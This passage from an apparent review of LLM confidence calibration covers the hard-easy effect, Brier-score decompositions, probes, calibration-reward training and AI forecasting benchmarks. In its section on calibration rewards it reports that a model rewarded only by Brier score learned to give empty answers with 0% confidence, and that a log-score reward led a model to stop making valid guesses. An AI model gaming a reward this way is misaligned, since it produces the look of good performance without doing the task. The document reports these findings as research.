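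As in the comparison of larger and smaller models, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises whenever confidence changes by less than one point for each point of accuracy. Merkle shows in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, appears in almost any realistic series of tests. Even judges who are perfectly calibrated on every question will normally show it, as will people who answer at random. The effect therefore doesn't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

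### How much of the effect is an artefact?

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the hard-easy effect in people comes from how researchers measure it. Random error contributes, and so does using the same count of correct answers to judge both how hard a test is and how overconfident someone is. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always reports 75% confidence. If luck gives her 80% on one test and 70% on the next, she looks underconfident on the "easy" test and overconfident on the "hard" one. The ends of the scale add to the effect. With two possible answers, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so errors can only lower the reported confidence of someone who is certain and raise that of someone who is guessing.

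Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for the last two problems. They measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, so that the same chance errors would not affect both measures. The slope of overconfidence against accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20 and was no longer significantly different from zero. They advise caution about this figure because errors in the two corrections may add up.

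They also found that overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. Test writers may favour questions on which sensible reasoning leads to the wrong answer. In 95 data sets with questions selected in the usual way, average confidence was 73% and accuracy was 64%. In 35 with questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the world's countries, confidence was also 73%, but accuracy was 72%. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this difference, because among harder sets with the same accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was ten percentage points for selected questions and five for random ones.

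Several of these criticisms don't apply to LifeEval. Its scores are exact probabilities, and its measure of difficulty doesn't depend on the model's answers, so luck can't create the effect. A perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of zero. Random error and the ends of the scale may still contribute, but a slope near 1 means confidence carries almost no information about difficulty, whatever the cause.

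### Matching questions by difficulty

Most benchmarks have no equivalent of a life table. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) instead measured the difficulty of English exam questions by how often 5,226 other models got them wrong, in order to compare confidence in English with confidence in 16 African languages. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option questions that professionals translated from English. Seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered them, and confidence was the probability a model gave to the token for its chosen option.

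Accuracy averaged 69% in English and 35% in the African languages, while ECE rose from 0.24 to 0.43. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell from about 93% to 78%, a drop of 15 points compared with 34 points for accuracy. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.60.

The lower AUROC could mean that confidence works less well in African languages, or only that the questions are harder for the models in those languages. Grimbly compared the African results with several versions of the English set:

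| English questions used | African minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones, until accuracy matches | −0.001 |
| Comparison within groups of equal English difficulty | −0.191 |

Grimbly also discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched, and the gap stayed the same. Discarding easy questions instead removed the gap, although accuracy was again equal. The results differ because confidence in English answers itself separates right from wrong poorly on hard questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Yang and colleagues' reweighting would miss this effect, as random discarding does.

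The choice of English questions even reverses the ECE comparison. ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than on all the English questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English ones. Those hard questions may resemble the trick questions that Juslin and colleagues warned about. An analysis of ten models measured difficulty by the errors of the other tested models. On the hardest tenth of questions, English accuracy was 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Wrong answers there also tended to have higher confidence than right ones (AUROC was 0.37), so almost any other set of answers would look well calibrated by comparison.

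Comparing languages within groups of equal difficulty avoids relying only on such questions, but the difficulty is equal only in English. In the easiest four of the ten groups, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages than in English. The AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest, with a correlation of 0.86. Grimbly therefore concludes that the remaining AUROC gap could come from weaker confidence or from questions that are harder in translation. Machine-translating the questions back into English closed about a quarter of that gap.

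In the same data, English accuracy rose from 69% with Qwen2.5-7B to 82% with Qwen2.5-32B, and ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.15. In the African languages, accuracy rose only from 34% to 39%, and ECE fell only from 0.50 to 0.48. If both models were overconfident throughout, these figures imply that average confidence rose slightly in both cases. The larger model's ECE therefore improved mainly where it answered more questions correctly.

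Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its English error rate, if it started with the answers it was most confident in. The share was 7.6%, compared with 50.8% if confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly. Recalibrating the confidence values for each language cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share.

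## When a method improves the score, what has improved?

Some methods change only a model's confidence, not its answers. Accuracy then stays the same, so any gain in the score must come from better alignment, and we only need to find out whether level or separation improved. Gains from training are harder to interpret because training can change the answers too.

### Rescaling the confidence

The simplest of these methods is *temperature scaling*, which pulls every confidence value towards 50% or pushes it away. It raises the odds of being right to the power 1/T:

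c′/(1 − c′) = [c/(1 − c)]^(1/T)

Setting T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75, because the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.60. Researchers choose the T that gives the best score on answers they have already graded.

The answer with the higher confidence before scaling still has the higher confidence afterwards, so AUROC doesn't change. In Murphy's split, each group keeps the same answers, so only reliability can change. (This holds when the method rescales a single confidence number. If it rescales the probabilities of several options at once, the ranking of questions by their top probability can change.)

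Temperature scaling also can't move a probability across 50%. If a model always reports 90% and is right 30% of the time, no temperature will fix it. Platt scaling removes this limit by also shifting the log odds by a constant.

A correction fitted on one dataset may not suit another. Xi and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, where it cut ECE from 0.178 to 0.047. On three other sets of factual questions, the same correction cut average ECE from 0.542 only to 0.294. Isotonic regression lowered ECE slightly further, to 0.013 on TriviaQA and 0.274 on the other sets. With either correction, AUROC stayed at about 0.825 on TriviaQA and 0.715 on the other sets.

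### Reading confidence from internal states

To improve separation, a method must use information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. Xi and colleagues looked for such information with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Their probe uses the activations from after the model finishes reasoning, just before it writes the answer. They trained the probe on about 10,000 graded TriviaQA answers, then tested both the probe and the stated confidence on the same set of answers to new questions.

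The table splits Qwen3-14B's improvement between Murphy's terms. The parts don't add up exactly, because the researchers binned the confidence values and some answers had no stated confidence.

| Dataset | Brier, stated | Brier, probe | Gain from reliability | Gain from resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.455 | 0.097 | 0.297 | 0.058 |
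| NQ-open | 0.416 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 0.054 |
| SimpleQA | 0.532 | 0.076 | 0.461 | 0.003 |

On TriviaQA, slightly more than half of the gain came from separation. On the other datasets, most of it came from level, because stated confidence was far too high. Almost none of the gain on SimpleQA, which looks the most impressive, came from separation. The model answered only about 7% of those questions correctly, and it would have scored 0.061 by always reporting its average accuracy, better than the probe's 0.076.

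The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650, so choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

Users of a chatbot can't read its activations, so Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's scores itself. They sampled the original model's responses to TriviaQA questions, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's score, and trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the result. This training could also change the answers. To separate the two effects, they trained another copy without replacing the confidence values. These are the results on TriviaQA:

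| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| Retrained with the original confidence values | 0.747 | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.173 |
| Retrained with the probe's scores | 0.748 | 0.033 | 0.919 | 0.097 |

The two retrained models are equally accurate, so the improvement from 0.173 to 0.097 comes from confidence. Retraining alone accounts for only 0.011 of the 0.087 gain. Unlike the calculations in earlier sections, this comparison doesn't require assuming how confidence would have changed with accuracy. On the other three datasets, the probe's scores cut ECE from 0.522 to 0.129 and raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.768, again with almost no difference in accuracy.

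A further experiment tested whether the probe's scores helped because of their level or their ranking. It compared them with labels giving the share of the model's sampled answers to each question that were right. These labels estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did, but training on them produced worse-calibrated confidence on new datasets, with an ECE of 0.228. Giving the labels the probe's range of values while keeping their ranking left ECE almost unchanged at 0.233, whereas giving them the probe's ranking while keeping their range of values cut it to 0.145. Most of the benefit on unfamiliar data therefore came from the ranking. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because it reflects information already in the model's activations.

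### Asking about effort instead

A model's own ratings may also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including effort, ability, understanding and pleasantness, with confidence always last. The models answered before giving any ratings, so accuracy was the same for all seven.

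Ratings of effort and ability often separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, and a high effort rating pointed to a wrong answer. On the harder tasks, the best rating beat confidence by 6.7 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. These figures use whichever rating worked best for each model, so the gain can't be negative and some of it may be luck.

Combining the ratings gives stronger evidence that they carry extra information. A model trained on all seven ratings (using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees) beat one trained on confidence alone by 10.7 points of AUROC for proprietary models and 16.9 for open ones on the harder tasks. Averaging the seven lowered AUROC by about ten points, because ratings such as pleasantness added mostly noise.

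Bhattacharyya and colleagues also used Murphy's split and found that effort gave less over-optimistic estimates than confidence. Unlike the gain in AUROC, this result depends on how researchers convert a rating such as "effort 7 out of 10" into a probability of being right, which makes it harder to interpret.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a simple reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty equal to the squared error of the stated confidence:

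reward = y − (c − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

The reward needs both a correctness term and a Brier term. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which produced a perfect Brier score of 0.00 with zero accuracy.

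The choice of scoring rule also matters. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on the log score. If a log-score penalty replaces the squared error in the formula above, the expected reward for an honest answer is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence then scores better, because it earns zero. In a guessing game designed to test this, Damani and colleagues found that the model stopped making valid guesses. This did not happen on real questions, where accuracy was 59.5%.

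The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B and used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers also tested the models on six datasets not used in training.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Other six: accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
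| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The next table shows how much of each improvement on HotpotQA comes from accuracy under each of the two splits. For Murphy's split, this is the change in uncertainty. Damani and colleagues don't report B1 and B0, the squared errors on right and wrong answers, so the last column uses estimates. These assume that the untrained model always reported 93% confidence and the correctness-trained model always reported 100%, which reproduces the two models' Brier scores to within 0.01. They also assume that the third model was calibrated and that its confidence was as spread out among right answers as among wrong ones.

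| Change | Brier gain | Accuracy's part, Murphy | Accuracy's part, B1/B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained to correctness reward | 0.16 | 0.01 (4%) | 0.22 (about 135%) |
| Correctness reward to both rewards | 0.16 | 0.00 (−1%) | −0.01 (−3%) |
| Untrained to both rewards | 0.32 | 0.00 (1%) | 0.12 (37%) |

The B1/B0 split better describes what happened in the first row. The correctness reward raised average confidence from about 93% to 100%, which by itself would have made the Brier score worse. The score improved only because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and both ECE and the Brier score got worse, which supports this reading.

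The two splits disagree even more for OLMo-2-7B, where the correctness reward raised accuracy from 16.4% to 61.7% and improved the Brier score from 0.78 to 0.38. Under the same assumptions, the B1/B0 split attributes about 109% of that gain to accuracy. Murphy's split attributes −25% to it, because its uncertainty term is higher at 61.7% accuracy than at 16.4%.

The result in the second row hardly depends on the choice of split. The two trained models differ in accuracy by only 0.9 points, so under the B1/B0 split accuracy can account for at most 0.009 of the gain, whatever B1 and B0 are. Adding the Brier reward therefore improved the confidence itself, mostly its level. The correctness-trained model's reliability term was about 0.137, and removing it accounts for roughly five sixths of the gain. Better separation accounts for the rest.

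In the third row, the B1/B0 figure averages two quite different results. The extra right answers improve the score by 0.19 with the untrained model's confidence but by only 0.04 with the trained model's, because wrong answers worsen the score less once the model has learned to give them lower confidence.

Other versions of the experiment show that level is easier to train than separation. Damani and colleagues took the correctness-trained model and rewarded only the part of the response that discusses and states confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The resulting Brier score of 0.24 is no better than the model would get by always reporting its average accuracy. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to judge the same model's answers, reached an AUROC of 0.66 and a Brier score of 0.22, so almost all of the improvement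 was possible without changing any answers.

High accuracy can hide what the correctness reward does to confidence. On CommonsenseQA, all the models were right about 90% of the time. The correctness-trained model looked well calibrated there because it reported 85% to 100% confidence, as it did on every other dataset.

### Matching confidence to consistency

Training can also align confidence with something other than correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward *faithfulness*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. The model also predicts how faithful its own confidence values are. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those for which this prediction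 is accurate. Correctness and ordinary calibration make up smaller parts of the reward.

| Model and training | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
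| Qwen3-8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues describe this Brier score as comparing correctness with the consistency of the model's answers, not with its stated confidence. With metacognitive feedback, Qwen3-8B's score improved by 0.12 while its accuracy rose by two points. Accuracy can therefore explain at most 0.02 of the gain under the B1/B0 split, and even less under Murphy's. For Llama, the score improved by 0.07 and accuracy rose by ten points. Accuracy could explain that whole gain under the B1/B0 split, but it would explain none of it under Murphy's, because the uncertainty term rose.

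The Llama results also show that more faithful confidence is not necessarily better calibrated. Metacognitive feedback made Llama's confidence more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did, at almost the same accuracy, but gave it a worse Brier score. This can happen because faithful confidence is high when a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

The Brier score was more misleading when the researchers compared two ways of choosing training examples. With randomly chosen examples, Qwen3-8B had its best Brier score, 0.18, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. Its Brier skill score, calculated from these averages, was −0.02. With examples chosen using the model's own assessments, the Brier score was slightly worse at 0.19, but accuracy was 57% and the skill score was 0.22.

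### What models learn from being trained on their own accuracy

Even a model trained to predict its own correctness may learn to report its consistency instead. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The training added separate components that only produced the prediction, so it did not change the accuracy being predicted.

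Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because the researchers asked the models to state a number before training but read it from a probe afterwards.

They then compared the predictions with *output consistency*, which is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

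On arithmetic problems that closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about topics left out of training, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose the wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy of guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower.

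The same difference appeared when the researchers tested models on subjects outside their training. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions tracked consistency more and accuracy less as the questions became less similar to the training data. The predictions also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy. The models apparently learned both a general way to estimate how consistent their answers are and a more local record of which topics they get wrong.

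Yax and colleagues point out that consistency predicts correctness better in a more competent model, because more of its consistent answers are right. A model that only reports its consistency would therefore become better calibrated as its knowledge improved, without getting any better at noticing its confident mistakes. Xi and colleagues found the same problem on multiple-choice questions. When their model chose the same wrong answer in every ordering of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average confidence of 67%.

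The study covers only small models answering factual or arithmetic questions without written reasoning. A model that reasons at length might catch some of these mistakes by checking its work.

### When accuracy and the Brier score improve but ECE gets worse

Higher accuracy doesn't always improve calibration. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Laya, a classifier with about 421 million parameters that returns a probability for every option. Laya had to choose one of 60 labels for each request in MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant. Joy first asked for the label directly. He then asked Laya to choose among 18 broad categories, asked separately for the specific label within each category, and multiplied the probabilities.

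| Laya on MASSIVE | Accuracy | Brier (0 to 2) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.8% | 0.884 | 0.046 |
| Two stages | 33.0% | 0.841 | 0.124 |

Accuracy rose by 9.2 points and the Brier score improved, but ECE nearly tripled. The 95% interval for the rise in ECE was 0.044 to 0.096. ECE also rose when computed with 10 or 20 bins instead of 15.

A model's Brier score can improve while its ECE gets worse, because the Brier score also rewards separation, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and always reports 50% confidence. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.25. It then improves to 60 right answers, reporting 100% on 50 questions, of which 42 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 18 are right. Its Brier score improves to 0.205 because its confidence now helps separate right answers from wrong ones.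 Its ECE rises to 0.15 because it is overconfident in both groups.

Laya's Brier score could also improve when the correct label gained probability but Laya still chose a different one, because Joy adds up the squared errors over all 60 labels. The two-stage method raised the correct label's probability by about ten percentage points on average. ECE depends only on the chosen label. If Laya was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in its chosen label rose from about 28% to 45%, more than its accuracy did.

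Laya's original ECE was low partly because the model was rarely right and rarely confident. Some of that ECE may also have been due to chance. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for similar models, compares each ECE with the one a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence values would get from random variation. For 1,000 answers in 15 bins, that could be around 0.03. The direct method was therefore close to calibrated, while the two-stage method clearly was not.

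The broad categories probably caused much of the trouble. Laya's ECE for choosing the broad category alone was 0.258, and the two-stage method multiplies those category probabilities into the probability of every label. Laya's software also sets the temperature by the number of options. It uses 0.5 for 11 or more, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and between 1.76 and 1.91 for five or fewer, which evens them out. Splitting the question therefore changed the rescaling as well as the answers.

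## What changes when models forecast events instead of judging their own answers?

When a model judges its own answers, its accuracy affects what it has to predict. Elections and interest-rate cuts turn out the same way whoever forecasts them, so Murphy's uncertainty term is the same for every model that forecasts the same events, as it was for the rain forecasts in Niamey. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, therefore writes the difference in Brier score with only two parts:

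gain of A over B = (resolution of A − resolution of B) + (reliability of B − reliability of A)

"Accuracy" in this setting means information about outcomes, which counts towards resolution.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to five events, of which three happen, and a 20% chance to five others, of which two happen. The forecaster could improve by keeping the same two groups and changing its probabilities to 60% and 40%, which match how often the events happened. Or it could learn more about the events and regroup them, giving 100% to five events, of which four happen, and 0% to the other five, of which one happens.

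We can also treat each forecast as an answer, "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. The confidence is then 80% in every answer at the start, 60% after the correction and 100% after learning more. The Brier scores stay the same, but the split changes:

| Forecaster | Brier | Events: uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Answers: uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
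| At the start | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Corrects its level | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows more | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |

Learning more improves the score by 0.08 in both versions. The gain appears as higher resolution when the target is the event, and as lower uncertainty when the target is the forecaster's own correctness. Forecasting shared events therefore separates knowledge from the level of confidence without assuming how confidence would change with accuracy. But resolution then combines picking the right side with knowing which picks are doubtful, which are measured separately when forecasters judge their own answers.

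### Why the questions have to be the same

Forecasters' Brier scores are directly comparable only if they answer the same questions. Two sets of questions have the same uncertainty term whenever the same share of events happens, even if one set is much harder to predict. Five certain events and five impossible ones have an uncertainty of 0.25, and so do ten fair coin tosses that come up heads five times. A perfect forecaster scores 0 on the first set, but someone who correctly gives every toss a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 on the second. The whole difference appears as resolution, although it comes from the questions.

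Differences between questions can affect Brier scores far more than differences between models. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven models and found that the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores and the choice of model for 0.5%.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, give an example with real forecasts. They asked six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, without news articles or market prices. About half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. The paper gives Murphy's terms only for a model it calls "Opus", without a version number:

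| Questions | Brier | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.207 | 0.233 | 0.023 | 0.048 |
| Later | 0.193 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0.034 |

Opus's Brier score was better on the later questions than on the earlier ones, but uncertainty fell by more than the score improved, and its Brier skill score fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10. Its level was better on the later questions and its resolution was worse, as one would expect if it had learned some of the earlier outcomes in training.

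The same caution applies to comparisons between topics. Li and colleagues conclude that topic matters far more than the choice among the leading models. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. Some of that gap may come from the share of questions that resolved "yes", which the paper doesn't give by topic. The geopolitics score is also based on only 34 questions.

Some benchmarks adjust for difficulty when forecasters answer different questions. ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with people, estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the Brier score (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of all systems on the question. These adjustments make total scores fairer to compare, but an adjusted score is no longer an average of squared errors, so Murphy's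 terms don't add up to it.

### Do newer models know more, or only have a better level?

Li and colleagues also compared pairs of models on the later questions both had answered. A negative difference means the second model was better.

| Models compared | Questions | Difference in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 1,152 | +0.004 | −0.004 to +0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 | 1,501 | +0.009 | +0.001 to +0.017 |
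| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | 1,502 | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 1,152 | +0.004 | −0.005 to +0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | −0.003 | −0.011 to +0.004 |

The larger Qwen model was clearly better than the smaller one, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 was no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though its training data ran until January 2026 and may have covered the outcomes of about 480 of these questions.

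We can't split the Qwen gain exactly without Murphy's terms for each model, but we can compare Qwen2.5-7B's score with the score for always reporting the base rate (the share of questions that resolved "yes"). Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the base rate's 0.216. It could have improved by 0.018, three quarters of the gap to the larger model, by giving every question the base rate, which would have taken no knowledge of any particular event.

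*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to splitting the score into its terms for successive models. Its 1,499 AI-written questions concern events in late 2025. One model searched the web, and then the same model or a different one gave a probability based on the results. Because 29.2% of the questions resolved "yes", the uncertainty term was 0.207 for every forecaster. The table shows the gain from changing the forecasting model, calculated from the paper's rounded terms.

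| Change of forecasting model | Research by | Brier gain | From reliability | From resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.006 | −0.003 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then GPT-5 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.022 |

Resolution accounts for most of the gain in every row. In the first three rows, both models had the same research, so the better forecaster either used it better or had learned more in training. The last row compares successive models from one company, but some of the gain may come from GPT-5's research. The grading is another weakness. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro decided how the questions resolved, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. A human expert found four errors in a sample of 100. If Gemini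 makes similar mistakes when it grades and when it forecasts, its score is too favorable.

On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro also received research and forecasts on several related subquestions, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Reliability improved from 0.026 to 0.008, but resolution worsened from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra material seems to have brought the model's probabilities closer to how often events happened, without helping it separate events that happened from those that didn't. The overall gain is somewhat uncertain, since it appeared in 94.4% of resamples.

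ForecastBench does not appear to have published a comparable split. Since March 2026, its main measure has been the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, as a percentage. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reported 67.9% for the best AI systems and 70.6% for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A single index can't show how much of that progress came from better information and how much from a better level of confidence. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports Murphy's terms for four recent models, but for recalling past outcomes, not for forecasting.

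*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives indirect evidence. Leading models had about the same Brier score as prediction-market prices but a lower ECE, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. If both forecast the same events, this suggests that the market prices better separated events that happened from those that didn't.

Simulated worlds allow a more direct test because researchers can replay them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran two computer games to a certain point, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. They took the share of continuations in which an event occurred as its true probability q and scored a forecast f by (f − q)², which leaves out the part of the Brier score that no forecaster could avoid.

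Lee and colleagues tested 24 models and compared the results with a general index of capability. In a city-building game, more capable models had better scores (a rank correlation of 0.80), and their forecasts followed the true probabilities more closely (0.77). In a strategy game, more capable models' forecasts also followed the true probabilities more closely (0.72), but their scores were hardly better (0.18). Every model's forecasts in that game were too low on average, and even the best model's followed the true probabilities only weakly. Part of this underestimation may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers spread them evenly over true probabilities between 5% and 95%.

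### Bias, information and noise

Low resolution can have two causes. A forecaster may lack relevant information, or may react to things that have nothing to do with the event. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, proposed a model that tries to tell these apart. They introduce it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the forecaster predicts whether both tosses are heads. The expected Brier scores below follow from their description:

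| What the forecaster does | Forecasts | Expected Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss (information) | 50% or 0% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | 60% or 0% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 50% or 0% | 0.250 |

The second and fourth forecasters give 50% and 0% equally often, so we can tell only from the outcomes which one is using information and which is reacting to noise.

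For real events, the model replaces the coins with hidden quantities. All the evidence about an event, including evidence that nobody has yet, adds up to a number Z, and the event happens if Z is above zero. Z follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean m is set by the base rate. The forecaster's reading of the evidence, X, is also normal:

mean of X = m + b

covariance of X and Z = γ

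variance of X = γ + δ

Here b is bias, γ is information (from 0 for none to 1 for perfect foresight) and δ is noise. The forecaster turns X into a probability:

forecast = Φ(X / √(1 − γ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Besides the normal distributions, the model assumes that all forecasters in a group share the same b, γ and δ, that these values and the base rate are the same for every event, and that events are independent. It also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look just like those of unbiased, noise-free forecasters whose information is only γ²/(γ + δ).

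Noise can therefore be compared with Murphy's terms. If half of all events happen, an unbiased forecaster with γ = 0.5 and no noise has an expected Brier score of 0.167. Adding noise of δ = 0.5 worsens it to 0.232. Perfectly recalibrating the noisy forecasts would lower the score only to 0.210. About a third of the increase (0.022) is thus reliability error, because the noisy forecasts are too extreme, and the rest (0.043) is lost resolution. Satopää and colleagues count this kind of overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, so reliability error in Murphy's decomposition can come from either bias or noise.

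To divide a gain among the three components, the analysis changes them one at a time from the first group's value to the second's. Each component's share depends on the order of the changes, as with B1 and B0, so the analysis averages it over all six possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values.

Satopää and colleagues applied a model that separates the effects of noise, bias and information to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals (lower is better). Lower noise accounted for an improvement equal to 23.5% of the untrained individuals' score, lower bias for 15.0% and more information for 8.1%. Even training meant to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might also include systematic effects the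 model leaves out, although the model recovered the true values reasonably well in tests on simulated data.

### Similar scores by different routes

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this model to examine what training changes. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule. Two of the rules are from the beta family, which can weight errors more heavily in a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

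Each copy then made five forecasts for each of 965 new test questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.110. Gains are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score. The observed gains and fitted totals are calculated from the published figures.

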